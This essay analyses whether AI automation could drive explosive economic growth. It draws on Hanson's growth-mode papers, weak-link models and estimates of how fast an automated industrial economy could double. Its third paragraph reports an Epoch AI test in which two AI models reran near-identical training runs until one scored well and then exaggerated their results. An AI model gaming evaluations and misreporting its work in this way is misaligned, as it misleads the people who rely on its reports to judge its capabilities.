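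In an assessment at Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (the range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the speed-up to AI (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). This is the most direct evidence of acceleration so far, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). It also doesn't prove that the acceleration can sustain itself. That would require progress to keep speeding up without more chips or staff, and AI companies have been adding both.

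Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery without people. The team gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way to train AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The team then compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. According to Owen's full report (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, which is effectively no improvement.

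Both models also repeated almost identical training runs until one happened to score well, and then exaggerated their results. Two newer models probably knew the human method from their training data but still didn't fully solve the task, so they seem to have trouble carrying out ideas as well as finding them. The test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year ago. The models in this test could not run the research loop alone, but they might still be a great help to human researchers.

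METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues 2026) a similar gap between tasks that a computer can check and tasks that need judgement. In METR's measurements, the length of the tasks that leading models could complete doubled about every seven months from 2019, and more recently about every four months. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

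Progress on such tests may therefore be a poor guide to progress at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths projected from test scores with data from inside AI companies. At a success rate of 80 percent, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

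Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, has driven AI's gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the solutions. The method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

Gains in mathematics are weak evidence of a new growth mode because mathematics is unlike most of the economy. Mathematicians need no laboratories or factories, and a computer can check many of their proofs.

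Economic statistics come closest to measuring a growth mode directly. Davidson estimates that output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900, which doubles output per person every 35 years. A new mode would have to push growth far above that. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI's measured contribution to output is still small compared with its measured capabilities. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by a total of 1.4 percent over the next three.

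However, a new growth mode would be almost invisible in these statistics at first. An automated industry that made up 0.1 percent of the economy and doubled every year would add only 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year. If the rest of the economy stayed the same size, the industry would add about 3 points in the sixth year and about 20 in the ninth.

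## How much of the economy must the technology cover?

An automated industry could double its output every year and still add little to world growth if its products became so cheap that people spent almost nothing on them. Hanson discussed a version of this problem in March 1998, in the same paper as his electricity example. He gave reasons for doubting that any single technology could speed up the whole economy, and these can be used to test all four candidates.

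### The worst investment anyone still makes

People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save for it, so they demand a high return. Hanson wrote the return they demand as

r = p + ag,

where p is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and a measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. He set p at 3 percent a year and a at 1. Consumption per person was growing 2 percent a year, so investors would demand 5 percent. If it doubled every month, they would demand more than 800 percent.

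A few extremely profitable investments would not raise returns across the economy, because competition uses up most of their extra profit. Hanson's example was Microsoft, whose position in operating systems gave it many very profitable opportunities by 1998. But companies had earlier competed to win that position, and the cost of competing offset part of the reward. A firm that waits for a project to become highly profitable will probably find a rival already there, so firms start as soon as a project promises the ordinary rate of return.

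The ordinary rate of return is the return on the worst project that investors still think worth funding. A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects leaves the worst one as it was, so growth may not change at all. To raise the return on the worst funded project, a technology has to create so many good new projects that investors stop funding the poor ones. Hanson concluded that it would have to improve almost all forms of capital, including people's skills.

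A technology with such a wide range of uses will run into bottlenecks in many of them. Computer hardware was getting cheaper very fast in 1998, but it still took years to train people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them. Hanson also warned that some physical processes might be slow however fast computers became.

He thought all new technologies together might cause fast growth by around 2150. That date is a rough guess, because it comes from extending a trend through four estimates of how much people save, and the earliest estimate uses growth figures for 1750 that he called very crude.

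### Why labour looks different

By 2004 Hanson thought one kind of technology could start the next growth mode. He had objected that land and energy are only small costs, and in IEEE Spectrum he extended this objection to farming, mining, communications, transport and construction. Each is a small part of a rich economy, as is manufacturing, at less than 10 percent of US output. Wages are about two-thirds of income in rich countries, and Hanson argued that much of the rest pays for labour indirectly, since a company's profits largely reflect the earlier efforts of the people who built it.

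A simple formula shows how much these shares matter. Suppose that each input keeps the same share of total spending however cheap it gets, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. If an input with cost share c becomes m times cheaper, output is multiplied by

mᶜ.

The table applies this to a tenfold fall in cost.

| What becomes ten times cheaper | Share of costs | Output is multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
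| Physical capital used in manufacturing | 3.5% | 1.08 |
| All manufacturing | 10% | 1.26 |
| All physical capital | 20% | 1.58 |
| Labour | two-thirds | 4.6 |

The first and third shares come from *Re: Nanotech: Open Source or Proprietary* (2000), a mailing-list message in which Hanson estimated what nanotech factories would make cheaper. Manufacturing was then about 17 percent of the US economy, but most of that paid for things other than machines and buildings. His 3.5 percent is probably too narrow for a mature nanofactory, which could also make trucks, hospital equipment and parts for houses. The 20 percent row is a fairer estimate, but it is still far below labour's share.

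All four rows show level effects. If labour became ten times cheaper over twenty years, annual growth would be almost 8 percentage points higher during that period and then fall back. Growth would stay higher only if costs kept falling. If labour costs halved every two years, annual growth would be about 23 points higher, compared with 3.5 points if manufacturing costs fell at the same rate.

### Finney's question

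In 2004, Finney asked how Hanson's doubts fitted with his forecast. Part of the answer is that Hanson seems to have changed his mind in 1998. He dated the sceptical paper 30 March of that year and wrote the first version of his growth-mode paper in September. At the end of September, Hanson (1998) announced in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* that he had "finally" done a formal analysis of what machine workers would do to growth. When he revised the growth-mode paper, he titled his announcement *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (2000). Six months later, his talk *The Next Really Big Enourmous Thing* (2000) combined the historical pattern with a model of cheap robots.

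He could do this without giving up his test. In the sceptical paper, he had asked anyone who believed in a special technology to explain in standard economic terms how it would meet the conditions. Machine labour does well on the hardest condition because almost every investment uses labour. A shop that is barely worth opening because its staff cost nearly as much as it earns would become a good investment with cheap machine staff, as would many projects that nobody had thought worth trying.

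In Hanson's model of machine workers, output grows 45 percent a year. The formula in his sceptical paper implies that the worst investment would still have to return about 47 percent a year, compared with 5 percent in 1995. Cheap labour could keep returns that high only if its cost continued to fall, because investors would soon use up the opportunities created by any single fall.

The two papers also differ on time. In the September model, Hanson assumed that people can produce any kind of capital and use it instantly, and that it never wears out. These assumptions remove the slow physical processes he had worried about in March. The best answer to Finney, then, is that machine workers could meet the breadth condition, but the model doesn't include the time needed to build the machines.

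### When machines do all the work

Suppose that machines, including software and robots, replace people in every job. Output is then proportional to capital. Let A be the yearly output from each dollar of capital, s the share of output that people save and invest, and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. The growth rate is

g = sA − δ.

If capital is worth three years of output, A, the annual output per unit of capital, is one-third. If 25 percent of output is saved and 5 percent of capital depreciates each year, output grows 3.3 percent a year and doubles in 21 years. That is slower than the world economy grew in the late twentieth century, even though production requires no human labor.

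If there were always enough workers to operate new machines, a higher savings rate would raise growth permanently, rather than temporarily as it does today.

| Share of output saved | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.33 | 21 years |
| 80% | $0.33 | 3.2 years |
| 80% | $3 | 3.5 months |
| 100% | $8.40 | 1 month |

A savings rate of 80 percent would be extraordinary, but the machines' owners would receive almost all income and might reinvest most of it. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes how savings from capital and machine labour could eventually pay for further automation without any savings from wages.

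Savings alone cannot produce monthly doubling. Even if people consumed nothing, capital would have to produce more than eight times its own value every year, about 25 times as much as in the first row. Vinding reports in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* that the economist Bryan Caplan called Hanson's growth forecast "the single craziest claim" in *The Age of Em*. The formula shows that the forecast requires capital to be far more productive, as well as cheap workers, but it doesn't prove Caplan right.

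*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calculates that a humanoid robot could earn twice its cost in a year. If owners reinvested all of that in robots, the number of robots would double about every four months, which is about a quarter of the growth rate needed. Outside investment could make the number grow even faster at first. But the robots earn that much only while they are scarce. As they multiply, they drive down the wages they compete for, and they also need buildings, tools and power, which probably earn much less per dollar.

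Better technology could close the rest of the gap by raising A every year. Growth would then equal the rate of improvement plus sA − δ, so it would accelerate as A rose. Starting from the second row of the table, an economy whose capital improved 2 percent a year would take about 170 years to reach monthly doubling. It would take about ten years if all capital improved at the rate Hanson assumed for falling computer prices, but power stations and roads have never improved nearly that fast.

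Hanson gave three reasons in IEEE Spectrum why machine workers would speed up growth:

- A factory can make a worker much faster than parents and schools can. He thought this could easily double or quadruple the growth rate.
- The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown. Once most workers are computers, the cost of making workers falls at that faster rate.
- A faster-growing economy uses more computers and spends more on developing them, which should make them improve faster still.

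In his own model, the first reason matters less than he suggested, because most of the increase in growth comes from falling computer prices. The increase also depends heavily on the values he chose. If the exponents on labour, computers and other capital were all a fifth larger, the doubling time would drop from 18 months to less than six.

The results for the third reason are even more fragile. When machines take over less than 4 percent of labour's weight, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months in Hanson's variant with learning from experience, but only to 14 years in his basic model. Because such a small change has such a large effect, the model is good evidence that feedback from experience matters, but a poor guide to how fast the economy would grow.

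### A factory that needs no workers

Supporters of nanotechnology or space industry can object that Hanson put their technologies in the wrong category. A factory that copies itself without help makes manufacturing cheaper and also does the work of the miners, builders and mechanics otherwise needed to build the next factory.

The objection is right if the factory needs no help. But a commenter on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias imagined a factory that copies itself whenever a person pushes a button. Once there were as many factories as people could attend to, their number could grow only as fast as the population. In that case, as Dercuano's *self replication changes* argues, self-copying machinery would make capital goods abundant and raise the value of labour. Manufacturers might come to see their machine tools as a small part of their wealth, as brewers see their yeast.

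To remove the last human operator, engineers would need machines that could find ore, repair breakdowns and handle unforeseen problems, which would take much of the ability that people expect from AGI. The IEET's *Next Big Thing* (2005), a response to Hanson from the perspective of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, likewise describes a new industrial revolution driven by a blend of machines, robotics and supercomputer intelligence. A self-copying factory could therefore start a new growth mode, but the AI that ran it would be a large part of the cause.

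Even then, nanotechnology would replace only the labour that goes into making things. When someone on a mailing list suggested that it would also replace waiters and fast-food workers, Hanson, in *Re: No nanotech before AI* (2000), replied mockingly that this "Nanotechnology" was much better than his own "nanotech", since it could also cook dinner, give haircuts and plan holidays. By "nanotech" he meant atomically precise factories, which people would still have to work out how to use. The distinction is useful because people could know how to build a robot waiter's body without knowing how to make it wait at tables.

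### Weak links

So far each input has kept its share of spending however cheap it became. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1, where the elasticity measures how easily people can substitute one input for another. If the elasticity is below 1, an input that becomes cheap loses share to those that stay expensive. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967.

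Machines made farmers enormously more productive, but farming's share of output is falling towards zero, as Aghion, Jones and Jones point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Manufacturing's share is also falling in many countries. The three economists suggest that nanotechnology might one day automate all manufacturing, but the better nanotechnology worked, the smaller manufacturing's share would become.

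Aghion and colleagues think AI could have the same problem. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The share of tasks left for people shrinks towards zero, yet growth settles at a steady rate and labour still receives about two-thirds of income. The remaining human tasks are essential, so people pay more and more for them. Counting the tasks AI can do is therefore a poor way to predict growth.

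This is the most important difference between their model and Hanson's. Hanson also considered an economy in which people keep some jobs, perhaps because customers like being served by a human. If these jobs retain a fifth of labour's original weight, the doubling time in his model rises from 18 months to 27, which is not a serious obstacle to growth. But he used an elasticity of substitution of 1. With a lower elasticity, the same jobs would eventually limit growth to the rate at which people get better at them.

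Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate the most that partial automation could achieve. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share c of all costs, and nothing else changes. With elasticity σ, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

If the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, infinite productivity in software, which is about 2 percent of the US economy, would raise output by less than 1 percent. If AI made half of all paid work infinitely productive, output would rise by less than a fifth, even though that work is a third of the economy.

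But "nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, because the workers and machines that used to do the automated tasks could move to the remaining ones. If they were just as productive there, output would rise by a further factor of 1 / (1 − c).

| Share of costs that machines automate completely | Gain if nothing else changes | Gain if the freed workers and machines move |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
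| 10% | 4.6% | 16% |
| One-third | 19% | 78% |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 72 times |

The last column is too optimistic, since few programmers could immediately become good nurses. The columns still differ enough to matter, and the gap grows as automation spreads. However, even the 72-fold gain is a one-time increase in output. After it, growth depends on the remaining 5 percent, which Jones and Tonetti suggest might include tasks such as rewiring an old building or calming an elderly patient with dementia at night.

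Some historical evidence supports this argument. Charles Jones notes, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet its owner is not 100 million times as productive. Better machines raised productivity mainly because people used them for more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost at least 87 percent of their productivity growth after 1950 if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks.

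The evidence for that estimate is weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". They calculate that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If ChatGPT reported twice as much automation as there was, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

In one projection, AI continues the historical pattern and growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 percent a year by 2040, and output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second projection starts at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so its dates are probably too early even if its assumptions are right.

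In the slower simulation, growth is almost the same for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or will always leave 3 percent of tasks to people. Growth statistics could therefore look the same for decades in an economy heading for explosive growth and in one heading for stagnation.

### Can the last weak link go?

Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept that weak links matter but dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, puts Jones's fastest scenario at 13 percent growth by 2040 but predicts at least 30 percent, expecting automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would have a strong incentive to work on whatever was holding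 back the rest. He also suggests adding digital workers that accumulate through investment, and a separate loop for AI that improves AI.

Coey admits that suggesting such changes is much easier than modeling them. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) does model one mechanism, in which bottlenecks slow growth at first but also attract investment that can remove them. Machines in this model get better at a task as they collect data on it. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another, investors put more capital into the tasks with the least data, because those tasks limit output. The economy becomes fully automated in the limit. That could take a very long time, though, and the mechanism assumes that enough data will eventually let machines do any task.

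*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that verification will be the last bottleneck. Even if AI did 99 percent of the work, the paper argues, the 1 percent in which people check it would still prevent explosive growth. This is plausible as long as AI makes mistakes that other AI misses. It would stop being true if machines became better than people at checking, unless people insisted on checking anyway.

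*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that physical work, which has often been harder to automate than reasoning, could permanently require human labour. The argument assumes that there is at least one essential physical task that no amount of computing can automate. This assumption is surprisingly strong, because human bodies already do all these tasks using ordinary matter and about 100 watts.

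The economist Pascual Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary tasks. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when people do ever more of it or its value rises without limit. Maintaining power lines is probably a bottleneck, while playing professional football is probably supplementary, because the rest of the economy can keep growing with the same number of players. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work. Total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, but labour's share of income falls towards zero.

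Many jobs that seem permanently human may therefore not slow growth. An essay from the Niskanen Center observes that yoga tapes haven't replaced yoga instructors and seem to have increased demand for them. Yoga instructors would slow the growth of measured output only if people spent a large and rising share of their income on them. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* notes that labour's share falls towards zero in every standard model with sufficiently advanced automation, but questions whether it has to. Factories and power stations could still multiply even if people spent most of their money on human company. The physical economy would then grow much faster than you would expect from its share of spending.

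Brain emulation has an advantage in coverage, because once emulations were cheap enough for one mental job, they would be cheap enough for almost all of them. Hanson compared automation to a rising sea that floods one task after another. AI built from scratch has uneven abilities, so it will probably leave some jobs to people for longer. Computers could still take over those jobs quickly if people's advantage in them is small. In one of Hanson's examples, people's advantage over computers is three times as great in a job near the top of the range as in one near the bottom. Computers could then go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years, if their prices halved every two years and output per person grew 22 percent a year.

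### What becomes scarce next

Hanson's argument for labour also has a weakness, because it relies on today's cost shares. Labour receives two-thirds of income partly because it is scarce. If machines made it plentiful, its share could collapse, and the inputs he dismissed as small could become the main expense.

Suppose energy now accounts for 5 percent of costs and the elasticity is 0.5. The table shows what happens if everything except energy becomes more plentiful.

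| Supply of everything except energy | Total output | Energy's share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| As now | 1 | 5% |
| 10 times as much | 6.9 times as much | 34% |
| 100 times as much | 17 times as much | 84% |

Without more energy, output could rise at most twentyfold, however much the other inputs grew. Vinding similarly argues that if a million times as many agents worked on AI software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit their progress, and that improving this supply means improving most of the economy.

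Cost shares are therefore a good guide to which technology could start a new growth mode, but not to what the economy would need once that mode had begun. Cheap energy would do little for an economy short of workers, but an economy full of machine workers might spend most of its income on energy and equipment. Solar panels in space or molecular factories could then be worth far more than today, and growth would depend on how quickly machines could build more power stations, mines and factories.

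## How fast could physical production copy itself?

Once machines do all the work, an economy can grow only as fast as its equipment can make more equipment. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), output would double about once a year with today's production methods. That is about fifteen times as fast as the world economy grew in the late twentieth century, but growth at Hanson's two-week doubling time would be about 26 times as fast as that.

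### Robots and solar panels

Imagine an economy of only robots and solar panels, in which each robot needs one panel to run. A robot takes half a year to build another robot and half a year to build a panel, so adding one working robot takes a year of robot work. If the robots divide their time equally between the two jobs, their number grows at a continuous rate of 1 per year and doubles in about eight months.

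More generally, if a robot takes a years of work to build and its panel takes b years, the growth rate is

g = 1 / (a + b).

This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries. In the example, making robots ten times easier to build raises g only from 1 to 1.8. Even if robots took nothing to build, g would rise only to 2, because the panels would still take half a year.

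In a real economy, each industry uses the products of many others, and equipment wears out. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Steady growth with nothing left over for people to consume requires

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

For each unit of output, A gives the materials an industry uses up, D the worn-out equipment it has to replace, and K the equipment it needs to own. The von Neumann rate is the value of g at which all the industries can grow at the same rate.

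### The American economy without its workers

Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, filled in these tables with 2017 US government statistics on what each industry buys from every other. His essay summarizes a longer series he posted online as djbinder.

The main model has 398 sectors, plus two more that replace the workers. One makes robot bodies, each of which costs $30,000, runs around the clock and replaces about four full-time workers. The other runs data centres, where each server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 is much less certain than the figure for robots because it depends on how much computing matches a human brain, and plausible estimates of that span a factor of ten thousand.

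If factories run as hard as they could in a national emergency, the economy grows at 0.79 per year and doubles in just under 11 months. At ordinary working hours, doubling takes 15 months, or just over two years if robots and computing cost ten times as much. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

Working hours matter because most factories stand idle for much of the week. In September the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant that can make 10,000 humanoid robots a year, finishing one every ten minutes, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, less than a fifth of a year. If robots ran the line day and night, the same equipment could make more than 50,000 a year.

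He then added some of the things that would slow growth down.

| What the model includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency working hours | 0.79 | 10.6 months |
| Also worse ores and construction delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| Also people consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

Poorer ores would slow growth only slightly. As miners used up the richest copper deposits, the average ore went from about 2 percent copper in 1900 to 0.5 percent today. Halving the metal content doubles the rock they have to dig for each ton of copper. But mining is a small part of the economy, so even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed two to three times as much mining equipment per ton, growth would fall by about 0.02 per year. Manufacturers could also use aluminium instead of copper in most wiring.

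Construction delays cost more. Materials that sit in an unfinished factory for L years could have produced more equipment somewhere else, so the factory effectively costs

e^(gL)

times as much. At a growth rate of 0.79, a delay of six months makes it about 50 percent more expensive. The model assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because materials arrive gradually, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of construction. This seems reasonable, since Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days.

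How much people consume is harder to predict. Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services people received. He considers this reinvestment rate conservative, because countries and companies that reinvested less would fall behind their rivals.

Energy is the largest physical obstacle. Producing enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal instead would damage the climate. In a version of the model that leaves out equipment needed only by human workers, the economy doubles every 7 months with today's mix of fuels (a growth rate of 1.15 per year), but every 17 months if it runs entirely on electricity from today's solar panels (0.48 per year).

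### The first doubling

These speeds apply to an economy that already makes the right mix of goods. The American economy makes a lot of consumer goods and too little machinery and metal, so it would have to rebuild its industry first.

Suppose that investors put a share i of total output into a new automated sector every year. The sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g, and k is the amount of capital needed for each dollar of yearly output. The new sector becomes as large as the old economy after

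T = ln(1 + gk/i) / g years.

With g = 0.6 and k = 3, the first doubling takes about four and a half years if i is 13 percent, roughly what Americans now invest in buildings, equipment and housing. If i is 0.1 percent, 130 times lower, it takes twelve and a half years, only eight years longer.

A more detailed model with 71 sectors gives similar results. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because the United States now makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Energy production takes longest to double, so it is a good guide to the size of the whole economy. The next table assumes that consumption stays at today's level and that new equipment works immediately.

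| Energy production | At ordinary working hours | At emergency working hours |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

With emergency hours, half of output reinvested and an average delay of half a year, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second only 2.3. Prices of physical goods would probably rise during the first few years, because investors would compete for machinery and construction workers. Binder thinks more people might work in factories during the boom.

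In the model, the economy needs about 20 million robots by the fourth year. Manufacturers shipped just over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 (Yu, 2026, *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*). Starting from a stock of 100,000, the number of robots would have to double about every six months for four years. That is very fast, but the robots need not be humanoid, and they would be a small part of the equipment the economy has to build.

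### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimated a similar starting speed by rougher methods and then asked how much faster growth could become. They expect an industrial explosion to start later than an intelligence explosion and move more slowly at first. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but building millions of robots takes years.

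In Davidson and Hadshar's first stage, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise each of them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions would double what a worker produces, better management would triple what a firm produces, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double the workforce. Together these gains multiply to twelve, which they round down to about ten times today's physical output.

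A tenfold increase in output is probably too high an estimate without much new equipment, and it would also need ten times the materials. In Binder's model, going from ordinary to emergency hours raises the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.79. The gain in output would also happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

Robot factories take over in the second stage. Many factories make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the system as a whole can reproduce itself even though no single robot does. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. To estimate how long self-copying robots would take, Davidson and Hadshar compared what American manufacturers produce with the equipment they own. In 2022 the manufacturers added 2.6 trillion dollars of value using 5.4 trillion dollars of physical capital (the note mistakenly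 prints billions). At that rate, capital takes about two years to produce its own value. If manufacturers reinvested continuously, so that new equipment also started producing, the stock would double in about 1.4 years, before allowing for wear.

The comparison leaves out the time needed to build complex factories and the cost of labour, which would slow doubling, as well as night shifts and better management by AI, which would speed it up. Davidson and Hadshar think better management could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and their final estimate is about a year or less.

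Davidson and Hadshar also calculated that a $100,000 humanoid robot could pay for itself in five months if it worked three times as many hours as an American manual worker and did the work twice as well. But today's robot makers spread the cost of their factories over many years, while a fast-growing industry would have to pay for new ones almost immediately. Building those factories in weeks would also be very expensive. They therefore lengthened the estimate to one to two years, then shortened it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

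Their agreement with Binder is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they credit him with suggesting the first method and both estimates use US data on capital and output.

Growth would then speed up as manufacturers learned to make robots more cheaply. If a robot costs half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. In the industries that Davidson and Hadshar looked at, costs usually halved after production had doubled between one and ten times. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, and they expect one to five for robots. Starting from a doubling time of one year, this is what it would take to reach two weeks:

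| Doublings of production that halve the cost | Growth in the robot stock by then | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26-fold | 1.4 years |
| 3 | about 18,000-fold | 4 years |
| 5 | about 12 million-fold | 7 years |

Robots have room for that much growth because people had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when the note appeared. Davidson and Hadshar's middle estimate is that robots could be doubling every few hours by the time they reach the limit that Earth's sunlight can support. But Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other equipment might improve more slowly and hold the robots back. Power and steel are already huge industries, and sunlight on Earth leaves room for only about 13 more doublings of energy use. If the cost of all equipment halved with every three doublings, its doubling time would fall from a year to about 18 days after those 13 doublings. If each halving took five doublings,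 the doubling time would still be two months.

In the third stage, nanotechnology, machines become much smaller because small things are faster to build. Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the limit on how fast machines could copy themselves. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and their population can double in days. Rats are stronger and more capable, but their population takes about six weeks to double, three times as long as Hanson's economy. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robots could eventually double in days or weeks.

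Animals are a poor guide to the speed of an economy, because other organisms have already made their food, just as Drexler's assembler relies on a bath of ready-made chemicals. Animals could also understate that speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a species, unlike an economy, cannot make a large short-term sacrifice to build infrastructure that would let later generations multiply faster.

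### From a year to two weeks

A two-week doubling time needs a growth rate of 18 per year, about 23 times Binder's central figure. At ordinary working hours, growth would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61 per year even if robots replaced human labour at no cost. Free energy would help more, but in the version without equipment for human workers it would raise growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months.

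With today's methods, physical production could not double in two weeks, because the machine tool industry alone would take longer. Makers of machine tools would need 29 days to produce all the machine tools that they and their suppliers need to double capacity. An industry's growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by this time, so the limit for machine tools is 12.6 per year. At that rate, the industry's capacity would take 20 days to double, even if no other industry slowed it down.

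Delays would also become far more expensive. At a rate of 0.79 per year, holding materials in an unfinished factory for three months raises the factory's effective cost by about a fifth. At 18 per year, the same delay makes the factory about 90 times as expensive. Builders would have to finish new factories in days or weeks.

Energy systems have the same kind of limit. A system's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that depends on such panels cannot double in less than about a week. Large solar installations today have a payback time of about a year.

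Panels take that long mostly because manufacturers build them to last 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel only has to last long enough to help make its successors. Binder's series includes a design for a solar grid that lasts one year. Its panels are plastic film, like the sheets farmers spread over soil, and weigh about 100 grams per square metre. They absorb light with two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron-air batteries store electricity for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. The whole system generates as much energy as it took to build in 10.4 days.

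The factories that make the grid also take energy to build. This hardly matters in a slow economy, because a factory has decades to repay it. In a fast one, the average machine has existed for only 1/g, so it has made very little yet. Including the factories, the payback time in days is 10.4 + 154g, with g measured per day. The growth rate can be no more than 1 divided by this, so at its fastest

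g = 1 / (10.4 + 154g),

which gives g ≈ 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in construction and processing raise it to 16 days. Across four versions of the design, with and without storage and long power lines, the doubling time is between about ten days and a month, even if materials lose twelve days at every step between factories.

This result relies on several things that engineers have yet to demonstrate. No one has produced this type of perovskite cell at large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. An AI model, Claude, estimated how light the factories could be. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the grid would take about a month to double. The grid would also use up known reserves of iodine and caesium by the time it reached about five times today's world energy use, after little more than two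 doublings. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, but the panels would need a recipe without caesium.

A grid is also only part of an economy. Mining and smelting could probably keep up, but vehicles, robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains. The series includes no comparable design for making them in weeks.

Nanotechnology might make all this equipment faster to build, but energy would still limit growth. Molecular machines that store electricity overnight and send it across a continent need batteries and wires, which take energy to make, and this keeps the doubling time at weeks. If the machines could do everything on site, the thickness of their solar panels would set the limit, and energy production might double in several days. Algae double even faster, the quickest every couple of hours, but they cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances.

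AI that ran today's factories could therefore start a growth mode with a doubling time of about a year, but not two weeks. Doubling in two weeks would require redesigning almost every kind of equipment to be light, short-lived and quick to build. AI might design this equipment, and molecular nanotechnology is one form it could take.

### Chips, rules and customers

Computer chips are the most obvious thing that might hold back an automated economy. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory, considers AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. It predicts that, even with humanoid robots, such AI would raise growth in advanced chip capacity from 14 percent a year to only about 17 or 18 percent over the next two to three years. At that rate, capacity would double about every four years.

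Robots would do little to speed up chip production because chip factories already run almost automatically, apart from repairs. New factories need lithography machines that only ASML can make, and customers wait 12 to 18 months for them. A silicon wafer can also take months to pass through thousands of steps, and engineers often can't tell what went wrong until the chips are finished.

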